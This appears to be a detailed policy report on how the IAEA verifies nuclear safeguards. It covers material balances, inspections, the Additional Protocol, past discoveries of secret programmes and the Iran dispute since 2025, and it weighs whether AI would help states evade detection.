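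Repeating a measurement reduces random errors, because they tend to cancel out, but not a systematic error, such as a scale that always reads slightly low. The agency estimates how large the combined error should be and compares it with the material unaccounted for. If the standard deviation (the typical size of the error) were 0.5 kilograms in this example, a difference of 0.4 kilograms would be unremarkable. The agency might investigate only if the difference exceeded three standard deviations, or 1.5 kilograms, which would happen about three times in a thousand from measurement error alone. A lower limit would catch smaller losses but raise more false alarms, which take time to resolve and may lead to accusations against an honest operator.

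The agency checks the operator's figures against its own measurements and makes its own estimate of the material unaccounted for. It also adds up the differences over several years to see whether they point in one direction. A run of small losses may be suspicious even if each could be due to error.

### The problem of large plants

Critics have long argued that this method works worst at large plants, where it matters most. Measurement errors grow with the amount of material that passes through a plant, but a significant quantity stays the same. The IAEA gives expected uncertainties, based on operating experience up to the 1970s, of 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent for a plant that makes plutonium fuel, and 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. An uncertainty of 1 per cent is a small fraction of a significant quantity at a pilot plant, but several significant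 quantities at a plant that separates several tonnes of plutonium a year.

The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that the material balance alone gives a low chance of detecting a diversion where a very large stock or throughput makes the uncertainty large. Better instruments help, but measurement would have to improve enormously to bring the error at the largest plants well below 8 kilograms.

The agency's main answer is to check material throughout the year instead of relying on the yearly balance. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator supplies detailed figures as the work goes on, so the agency can draw up balances much more often. Each balance then covers less material, and a sudden loss shows up sooner. Unattended detectors measure material as it moves, and the agency may inspect continuously at plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

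Fuel fabrication plants send frequent reports on their activities to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the reports with what they find. This lets the agency cover all transfers of material within the country, because the operator has to submit its figures before it knows whether inspectors will come. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look for unreported changes, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level.

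These measures don't remove the measurement error. A scale that reads low will still read low even if the operator draws up a balance every week, and its errors add up over the year. But missing material also has to leave the plant, and the detectors, cameras and inspectors provide evidence of movement that does not depend on the accounting records. The criticism is therefore right about accounting but less damaging to the system as a whole. How much less is hard to say, because cameras, visits and balances are not easily combined into one detection probability. Few non-nuclear-weapon states operate large reprocessing plants, so this weakness affects only a small share of the countries under safeguards.

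### The yearly conclusion

Every year the agency evaluates a state's reports, its own findings and other information, such as satellite images and news, to draw a conclusion about that state. In 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The other 15 had little nuclear material and still used an outdated protocol, which limits what they have to report and what inspectors may do. The IAEA has decided that it can no longer draw a conclusion for such states.

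The IAEA draws stronger conclusions about some states than others. According to its summary, reposted by Energy Jobline (2025), it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 other states with both agreements, it could draw this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. It drew the same limited conclusion for 31 states without an Additional Protocol. In the remaining eight, the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan, safeguards cover only selected plants and material.

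These checks are meant to give what the agency calls credible assurance, and it accepts that absolute assurance is impossible. It also has more to check each year with limited money. IAEA safeguards chief Massimo Aparo said of the 2024 figures that the workload "will only keep growing" as more countries turn to nuclear power. By July 2026 the agency was applying safeguards in 192 states, and Madden reports that Aparo considers its operating environment more financially strained than ever. If money is short, the agency may have to measure fewer items or visit less often, which would reduce the chance of detection. Under the sampling rule, cutting the sample from 21 to 7 in the store with 100 containers lowers that chance from about 90 to about 50 per cent.

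### Whether better planning changes what inspectors see

An AI system that gathers open information could explain these checks to a government in an afternoon, but the government would gain little. The IAEA already publishes its sampling rule, and the rule works just as well when everyone knows it, because a planner who knows that inspectors will measure 21 containers still does not know which ones. However well a government plans a diversion, the material it removes is still missing from the inventory. At a large plant, the operator already knows more about its own measurement errors than it could learn from any public document.

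The conversion times are even less sensitive to AI. The agency assumes that the state already has all the plants it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has made the weapon's other parts, so the conversion times do not become obsolete if AI helps a state prepare faster.

AI could still make a discovery less useful by leaving other governments less time to respond. Suppose inspectors detect a diversion after a month and the state needs another year for weaponization. Other governments then have that year to respond. If AI has helped the state do most of the weaponization work beforehand, they may have only weeks, even though inspectors detected the diversion just as quickly.

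AI could also affect how the agency divides its effort. Under its older criteria, the agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Since 2014 it has designed a separate approach for each state, based on the technically plausible ways in which that state could acquire weapon material. One factor is the state's technical capability. If AI let a state do more than its industry and past experience suggested, the agency might underestimate how plausible some routes are and check them too rarely. The effect is probably small because this capability depends largely on plants and equipment, which AI does not supply. The agency can also revise its assumptions.

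Instead of diverting material from a declared plant, a well-informed government could build up a lawful stock under inspection and shut the inspectors out only when it was ready to use the material. The inspectors would know how much it had but could not stop it. The government could also try to make material at an undeclared site, where the agency has no seals, cameras or records to check.

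## How inspectors look for undeclared facilities

A state can make weapon material at an undeclared plant while every seal at its declared plants is intact and every material balance closes. Checks at declared plants show whether the state's reports are correct, but they cannot show that the reports are complete, because an unreported plant does not appear in the accounts and no material goes missing from the declared plants when it starts up.

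Comprehensive safeguards agreements always gave the IAEA the right to look for undeclared facilities, but few means of doing so. In practice, inspectors could get information and access only for what the government had declared (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a large secret programme that the agency had almost entirely missed on its yearly visits to declared sites. The agency responded with a reform called Programme 93+2 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021), which led in 1997 to the model text of the Additional Protocol.

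### What the Additional Protocol adds

States that choose to conclude an Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA about much more than nuclear material. The declaration covers uranium mines and mills, the use of every building on a nuclear site, factories that make certain parts for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, trade in listed equipment, and plans for the next ten years. It also covers research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, though for private research the state only has to make every reasonable effort to find out about it.

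A longer declaration gives inspectors more to compare. If a factory reports making far more centrifuge parts than the known plants could use, inspectors can ask why, and the protocol obliges the state to respond.

The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which means visits beyond the agreed points of a routine inspection. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for some places on a nuclear site. The model text grants less than the right to snap inspections anywhere that news reports often describe. At a place the state has never declared, inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples. If the results leave the question open, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means. States may also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial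 secrets or sensitive technology. The agency may not check declarations mechanically or systematically, so it has to choose where to go.

The agency uses complementary access sparingly. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, reports 140 such visits and 2,262 inspections for one reporting year, when pandemic restrictions were easing.

### Which states have accepted it

At the end of June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to its member states. Guinea and Somalia have since brought protocols into force. Once a state has a protocol in force, the agency evaluates whether it can conclude that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. It reached that conclusion for 75 states for 2025, the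 same number as the year before, and was still evaluating 63 others with a protocol in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

Most of the states without a protocol have little nuclear industry, but some of the others matter a great deal. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from January 2016 under the nuclear agreement, then stopped in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) said Iran had not engaged with it on unresolved issues from a 2025 report that assessed whether Iran had undeclared material. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed. Argentina and Brazil do inspect each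 other's nuclear plants through a joint agency.

Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 2026 that would let it enrich uranium and does not require an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in September that the protocol would be the "ideal setup" but that the agency would get very similar powers over sensitive activities, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). The text, available by November, allows inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Grossi called this "very satisfactory". Short notice makes it harder to misuse a declared plant, but it does little to help inspectors find undeclared plants, which is the protocol's main purpose.

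### Samples and satellite images

An environmental sample is usually a piece of cloth that an inspector has wiped over a surface. Work with uranium or plutonium releases particles too small to see. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle, so it can tell natural uranium from enriched. The IAEA uses its own laboratory at Seibersdorf and a network of others in 13 countries and at the European Commission. Several of these laboratories are learning to estimate the age of uranium particles, which would help distinguish recent work from old.

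A particle proves that nuclear material reached the surface, but not how much there was or whether anyone processed it there. The particle may have come on second-hand equipment from another country, which is how Iran explained particles that inspectors found in 2003. A sample without suspicious particles is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the surfaces the inspector wiped. Inspectors also need a reason to go to the building before they can take samples there.

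Satellite images can provide that reason without anyone's permission. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, Xinhua reports. That is about 15 for each state under safeguards, though most presumably show a few countries. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night, and some satellites pass over the same place often enough to track construction. The agency monitors North Korea mainly by satellite, and in November 2026 Grossi reported an extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

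But analysts were already watching Yongbyon because it is a known nuclear complex. An image shows the roof of a building and the traffic around it, but not the machines inside. Analysts might have no reason to order an image of a small centrifuge plant in an ordinary industrial building.

### Publications, trade records and intelligence

Scientific papers show who works on what, with whom, and often with which equipment. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes how the IAEA analyses scientific papers and satellite images to check that states' declarations are complete. If an institute publishes on reprocessing chemistry but the state's declaration omits it, the agency can ask the state about that specific discrepancy. News reports and company websites can reveal other discrepancies.

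This source is limited because governments decide what their weapons scientists publish. The open record is therefore fullest for work that nobody wanted to hide, and much of that work has civilian uses. Analysts also have to watch for fakes. Oak Ridge warns of AI-generated information, including manipulated satellite images.

Inspectors can compare a state's declaration with trade information from other states. Under the Additional Protocol, an exporting state reports its shipments of listed nuclear equipment, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them. If the importer cannot account for an item, inspectors know what to look for. Some governments also volunteer information about suspicious orders that their companies refused. But most dual-use goods are not on the protocol's list, and parts that a state makes at home leave no trade record. If Kemp is right that nearly all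 states can build a simple centrifuge without imports, inspectors using trade data will find programmes that still have to buy parts abroad but miss the most capable ones.

The IAEA has no spies, so it depends on its members for intelligence. A tip from a member state can lead inspectors to a place that nobody outside the programme had thought of looking at, which the other sources mostly cannot do. But a tip may be wrong or dishonest. In 2003 the agency found that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium were forgeries. Governments pass on what suits them, and they may not let the agency show the evidence to the state it concerns, in order to protect their sources. Inspectors therefore try to confirm a tip by other means before they rely on it.

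### Evaluating a state as a whole

A team of IAEA staff, called a state evaluation group, puts this information together for each country. It first identifies the technically plausible routes to weapon material, which are called acquisition paths. One path might be to divert used fuel from a declared reactor and reprocess it at a secret plant. The group estimates how long the state would take to complete each path and classes it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model undeclared facility for these estimates. The model includes standard processing times and a list of the industry, equipment, knowledge and technology a state would need to build such a facility.

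The IAEA puts more verification effort into short paths and paths that involve sensitive material or processes. The group sets a target for detecting each step and chooses measures to meet it. For the path through used fuel, inspectors would check the fuel at the reactor, while analysts in Vienna would look for the construction, purchases and research that a reprocessing plant requires. If something seemed inconsistent, the group could ask for complementary access.

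Inspectors combine sources, so no single one has to prove that a plant exists. A new building and an unusual purchase mean little separately, but they are worth a visit if both are linked to the same institute. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they are not independent, for example when analysts ordered an image because of the intelligence tip it seems to confirm.

By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and where it had already concluded that nothing was undeclared. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, so the method mostly redirects effort. The agency is still adapting the method for states that give it less information, where a good analysis of secret paths would be most useful.

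### What some states object to

Russia led the criticism when the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors debated the state-level approach between 2012 and 2014. Under the older criteria, two countries with the same kinds of plant got the same inspections. Critics feared that officials' opinions of a government would now decide how closely it was inspected, and that rivals' intelligence would shape those opinions. They also feared that the agency was expanding its powers without its members' consent.

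The IAEA replies that the approach changes nobody's rights or obligations and that common standards let it "differentiate between States without discrimination". The legal claim is convincing, because the group can choose only from measures that the state's own agreement already allows. The claim about discrimination is harder to judge, because the agency keeps its analysis of each country confidential and a government cannot check whether it treated other states the same way. Standard times and written procedures reduce the room for opinion, and Russia was one of the 13 countries whose experts helped draw up the model facility.

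Inspectors can sample declared containers by formula because they have a list of them. They have no such list of undeclared plants, so someone has to judge which clues are worth following.

### Special inspections

A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the agency request a special inspection if it considers that the state's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job. Inspectors can then seek access to places that routine inspections do not cover. This power does not depend on the Additional Protocol, so it is the agency's main legal route to an undeclared site in a state that has no such protocol. The agency has used it only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for an inspection of work done under the previous regime. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT.

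A request for a special inspection is close to a public accusation. The Director General may need the Board's approval, and the best evidence may be intelligence that its owner won't let the agency share. If the state refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The agency therefore prefers to ask for complementary access or a voluntary visit, which lets it raise the same question with less at stake. Special inspections have also gone unused for so long that any new request would look like an emergency. Other governments would still learn something from a refusal, and the Board would have grounds to find the state in breach of its agreement.

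### Sampling a whole region

Inspectors normally need to suspect a place before they can take a sample there. With wide-area environmental sampling, they would instead collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points across a region and use the results to decide where to look. The model Additional Protocol provides for this only after the Board has approved its use and the procedures for it, and the agency has consulted the state concerned, but the Board has never given that approval.

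The technical case for a wide-area sampling network is too weak to compel its adoption, given the high costs and uncertain signals that Kemp's 2016 review described. Gas from lawful plants in other countries would complicate a search for secret reprocessing. Centrifuge plants release so little that finding nothing would be weak evidence against secret enrichment, the activity that inspectors find hardest to detect by other means. Governments may also dislike a search across their whole territory when nobody has named a suspicious site.

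### Where the mandate stops

The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear weapons, but it gives the IAEA the narrower job of verifying that nuclear material does not go into them. Many weaponization tasks need no nuclear material. Engineers can design a weapon on a computer and test many of its parts with harmless substitutes.

The Additional Protocol requires states to declare research on the fuel cycle, from uranium conversion to reprocessing, but not theoretical or basic science. A state's declaration can therefore be honest and complete without mentioning weapon design. An institute that studies enrichment only through reading and calculation may also have nothing to declare.

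Both agreements allow inspectors into military sites, and inspectors can ask about weapon work if they have reason to connect it with nuclear material. A government can dispute that connection more easily than the presence of a uranium particle, because it can reply that the research was for conventional arms. The 2015 agreement with Iran tried to go further by banning a list of activities useful for designing a weapon, but Russia disputed the IAEA's authority to verify the ban. Evidence of weaponization is therefore more likely to come from intelligence services than from inspectors.

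### Whether AI helps where inspectors see least

The desk work that AI speeds up most leaves few physical traces and lies partly outside the IAEA's mandate. AI's help to a weapons programme is therefore largely concentrated where inspectors see least. The usual reply is that a weapon still needs fissile material, and that inspectors can detect its production, which the mandate covers.

The reply can be tested on the invented ten-year programme, which has three years of knowledge work followed by seven of building and running a plant. Suppose outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding the plant in each of the seven years. Their chance of finding it before the material is ready is then 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79 per cent. AI that made the knowledge work instantaneous would leave this unchanged. If AI also halved the time for commissioning, cutting the seven years to five and a half, the chance would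 fall to 71 per cent. If it instead cut the yearly chance of discovery to 15 per cent, perhaps because the state had to order fewer parts abroad, the chance would fall to 68 per cent. With both changes, it would fall to 59 per cent.

The yearly chance is made up and would vary in reality, but in this example only AI's help with the plant weakens detection. Participants in an IAEA workshop in January 2025 took the possibility of such help seriously. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, lists enrichment and reprocessing among the possible uses of AI and calls for policymakers and industry to prevent misuse.

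AI could also make the agency's estimates of acquisition paths out of date. If a path takes two and a half years, of which nine months are desk work, AI that did the desk work in a month would shorten it to less than two years. The path would move from medium to near term and deserve more verification. The agency's project to refine these estimates ended in 2023, when AI could do much less of this work. But the agency periodically reassesses each state's technical capabilities, so it has a chance to correct any outdated estimates.

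The reply about material fails when a state already has the material and inspectors cannot see it, as in Iran since June 2025. If Iran recovered its highly enriched uranium, it could skip most of the work that inspectors are good at detecting through satellites, samples and trade records. It would still need some further processing, which might take only a small plant, and weaponization, where AI could help and inspectors have the least authority.

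## What inspectors and intelligence services have found and missed

The 20 per cent yearly chance of finding a secret plant in the invented programme was a guess, and the real record is too short to measure the chance. The main discoveries number seven: Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1992, Iran in 2002 and again in 2009, Libya in 2003, South Korea in 2004 and Syria in 2007. All six countries belonged to the NPT and had safeguards agreements with the IAEA at the time.

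### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq spent about ten years on secret uranium enrichment before the 1991 Gulf War, while IAEA inspectors visited the country regularly. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where the inspectors checked reactor fuel. They were entitled to see the fuel, and none of it was missing. Foreign intelligence services did not do much better. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began, according to the US Air Force's survey of the war, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

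After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors search anywhere, which gave them far more power than any safeguards agreement does. In June 1991, following up a defector's information and American satellite pictures, a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme within two weeks. In September another team found papers on weapon design and spent four days in a Baghdad car park refusing to hand them over. Iraq still hid part of the programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. It then admitted that in 1990 it had planned to divert its safeguarded reactor fuel to build a bomb quickly. Routine inspections did cover that fuel, and inspectors had checked it in November 1990.

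North Korea let inspectors in for the first time in May 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. But the isotopes in the inspectors' samples indicated at least three rounds of reprocessing, beginning in 1989. American satellite photographs then showed two sites that probably held waste from the undeclared reprocessing. The IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites, which North Korea refused.

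Nobody outside North Korea has established how much plutonium it had by then. The highest American estimates were enough for one or two bombs. In 1994 North Korea emptied its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct its history from the fuel. A deal with the United States that year froze the plants until 2002, and the first nuclear test followed in 2006. The inspectors had known within months that the declaration was false, but they never got into the two sites.

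Outsiders were slower to locate North Korea's centrifuges. Governments had suspected an enrichment programme for years, but in 2010 North Korea itself showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon, a complex that satellites had been photographing for decades.

### Iran, Libya and South Korea

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. American intelligence probably knew about Natanz already. Inspectors first saw it in February 2003, before the main halls held any working centrifuges. Under the older reporting rule that Iran still followed, it did not yet have to declare the plant. Inspectors found clearer breaches over the following months, as they took samples and asked about purchases. Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985 and had tested some of them with uranium it had not reported.

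The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006, as the advocacy group NIAC recounts. The Board had hesitated while European governments negotiated a suspension of enrichment. It acted after Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant and the talks broke down, according to the Arms Control Association.

In September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter about another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that it was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence services had watched it for years. Iran may have written because it had learned that they knew about the plant. The plant was still empty, and Iran didn't begin enriching there until about two years later, with inspectors present.

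American and British intelligence services uncovered Libya's nuclear weapons programme by getting inside the Khan network that supplied it. Libya opened secret talks with the two governments in March 2003. In October they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and in December Libya announced that it would give up the programme. Scholars disagree about whether the seizure, the invasion of Iraq or years of sanctions mattered most in that decision. The IAEA had been inspecting Libya's research reactor for two decades but learned of the programme only when Libya gave it up.

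In August 2004, months after its Additional Protocol took effect, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. It also acknowledged separating a very small amount of undeclared plutonium in 1982. Inspectors had found traces of the plutonium work in samples from the late 1990s and had been asking about it. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in breach, which Iran has since called a double standard. The amounts were far smaller than Iran's, and South Korea had reported the work itself.

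### Syria's reactor and its missing fuel

Syria began building a reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor around 2001. Israeli intelligence identified it, and Israeli jets bombed it in September 2007, before it was finished. Neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA until April 2008. Inspectors visited once, that June, after Syria had cleared the ruins, and Syria refused further visits. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its information suggested North Korean help (Al-Monitor (2026)). The Board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, but the investigation then made no progress for more than a decade.

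Bashar al-Assad's government allowed some new sampling before it fell in late 2024, and the samples contained traces of uranium (Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The new government promised full access, and on 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared store. Inspectors went there in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it already made into fuel rods (Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The total is more than seven significant quantities. The agency also established that Syria had made the fuel itself, at an undeclared plant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of three related sites had a role in planned reprocessing.

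The fuel for a bombed reactor had therefore sat in a store near Damascus for years without any inspector seeing it. Israel had watched the store, known as Site 99, for about two years before Syria declared it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Syria was open about the site partly because Israel had warned that it would bomb the store if nobody secured it (Nuclear Engineering International).

After two years of watching, outsiders still did not know exactly what was inside. Davenport cites American officials who described the material as yellowcake, a lightly processed form of uranium ore, but the inspectors found metal fuel rods, which are much stronger evidence of a link to the reactor. Excavation at the reactor site uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). On 9 September, nineteen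 years after the bombing, the Board agreed, with no state objecting, that Syria was no longer in breach (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

### Who saw it first

| Case | What the state hid | How long, roughly | Who found it first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Enrichment and weapon design | 10 years | A defector, then inspectors with postwar powers | Inspectors dismantled the programme, and the IAEA sought wider access in all states |
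| North Korea, 1992 | Plutonium beyond the declared amount | 3 years | IAEA inspectors, from samples | Refusal, a freeze from 1994 to 2002, a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran, 2002 | Centrifuge research and the Natanz plant | 17 years for the research, 2 for the plant | An exile group in public; foreign intelligence probably earlier | Inspections, then a report to the Security Council in 2006 |
| Iran, 2009 | The Fordow enrichment plant | At least 2 years | American, British and French intelligence | Inspections before enrichment began there |
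| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuge equipment and a weapon design | More than 20 years for the whole effort | American and British intelligence | Libya gave up the programme |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small laboratory experiments | 4 to 22 years | The state reported them, after inspectors had found some traces | Board expressed concern but found no breach |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor and its fuel | 6 years for the reactor, 19 more for the fuel store | Israeli intelligence | Bombing, then an investigation that ended in 2026 |

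Intelligence services probably made the discovery first in four of the seven cases (both Iranian ones, Libya and Syria). Inspectors clearly did so only in North Korea, where they had a declaration to check and a building to sample. Intelligence services can recruit an engineer or follow a shipment without anyone's consent. But they may keep what they know to themselves for years, as Israel did with the Syrian reactor until it was ready to bomb the site.

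Inspectors are better than intelligence services at establishing what was going on, because they can measure material and question the people responsible. They showed that the Syrian store held reactor fuel, and they dated Iran's centrifuge work to the 1980s. They are also a check on mistaken intelligence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Inspectors had been back in the country for three months and reported no sign of this, and the search after the invasion found none. In 1998 American analysts suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor or reprocessing plant at Kumchang-ri, but an American team that visited in 1999 found empty tunnels.

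Outsiders found three large plants, Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor, while they were still unfinished, two to six years after construction began. They took about 20 years to notice Iran's centrifuge research and South Korea's plutonium experiment. This fits the idea that research and planning leave far fewer traces than construction, though outsiders largely missed several plants that Iraq built before 1991.

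The clues in these cases included a ship's cargo, a reactor building, particles of plutonium and several people who talked. This suggests that AI, by speeding up reading and calculation, would have removed few of them.

### What the list leaves out

The table can't include programmes that nobody found, so its seven discoveries could mean that detection nearly always works or that it works about half the time. Suppose every secret programme runs for seven years. If outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of finding it each year, about one programme in twelve goes undetected, and seven discoveries would suggest that fewer than one other was missed. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, almost half go undetected, and seven discoveries would suggest that about six others were missed.

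New governments sometimes reveal nuclear work that their predecessors hid, which provides a partial check on what inspectors and intelligence services missed. South Africa's president announced in 1993 that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT. Foreign governments had long suspected a programme, because a Soviet satellite had spotted a test site in 1977, but they did not know how far it had got. Romania's new government reported a small plutonium experiment from the 1980s that outsiders had missed, and Syria's new government disclosed nuclear fuel that the previous one had hidden. None of these changes of government, nor those in Iraq and Libya, has exposed a full weapons programme in a country that nobody suspected. This is mildly reassuring, but few governments with the means to build a bomb have fallen.

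The public list may also omit programmes that an ally discovered and stopped quietly. The durations in the table are probably too short to represent secret programmes in general, because the table includes only programmes that somebody caught.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's present dispute with the IAEA began partly when Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018. The archive and other information led inspectors to places where they found uranium traces. The IAEA concluded in a May 2025 report that three of these sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme. Iran had kept material or equipment from it at a fourth site, Turquz-Abad, from 2009 to 2018, and nobody outside Iran knows where it went, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran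 Is Cause for Concern* points out that the IAEA's report contained no evidence of a secret programme still under way.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach over these sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and they have not returned to any of the bombed sites.

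The agency had a precise account of Iran's enriched uranium until 13 June 2025. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the June report to its Board, puts the stock on that date at 9,874.9 kilograms. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the more highly enriched material and estimated the other 8 from the plants' operating records. By the agency's measure, this material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. By December 2026 inspectors had not seen it for almost 18 months, although the agency aims to detect a loss within one month.

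Satellites have filled only part of the gap. The IAEA confirmed in February that Iran had stored material enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The vehicles might have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something unrelated. Grossi told Sputnik he believes the uranium is still at Iran's nuclear sites (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026), but no inspector has been able to confirm it.

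Diplomats think Iran's declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is in the same tunnels, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In early February Iran told the agency that the plant had been attacked, but did not say whether it had held anything nuclear. To confirm this, the agency offered later that month to start by examining the plant's design, if necessary at the Iranian atomic organisation's offices in Tehran, but Iran has still not let it inspect the plant. The IAEA also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them. Inspectors have therefore lost track of the uranium, the centrifuges and the plant, which are the main things Iran would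 need to make weapon material.

Several attempts to restore inspections failed. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026 and stopped all inspections again. In June, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Grossi read the memorandum as requiring access, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

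On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The agency's statute had required such a report since the June 2025 finding, but the Board had put it off at meeting after meeting to give Iran time, as the Western governments explained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. In October Grossi asked the Security Council for immediate access, which he said Iran was legally obliged to grant (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

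### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It has also accused the agency of passing secrets to the countries that bombed Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said Iran would not accept unlimited inspections while military threats continued, and that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause with effect (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, Press TV, Iranian state television, 2026). Iran also objected to an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme (*U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, EconoTimes, 2026).

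At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They repeated Grossi's position that no technical reason now prevents access and that inspectors have long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Their joint statement from September, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), had said that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement.

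The four governments are right about the law. Iran is still in the NPT, and the treaty lets a member leave with notice but not stay in without accepting inspections. Damage is also a poor explanation for Iran's whole refusal. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not touch, yet it inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the three months before the November meeting.

Iran's fear for its security is harder to dismiss. If it tells inspectors where its uranium is, a future attacker may learn the location too, even without a leak, because the agency's reports go to member states. The Western reply addresses whether inspectors can work safely in the ruins but gives no assurance against another attack, and one of the four governments did some of the bombing. But a state that wanted to hide its uranium would make the same argument, and inspectors cannot distinguish the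 two motives from outside.

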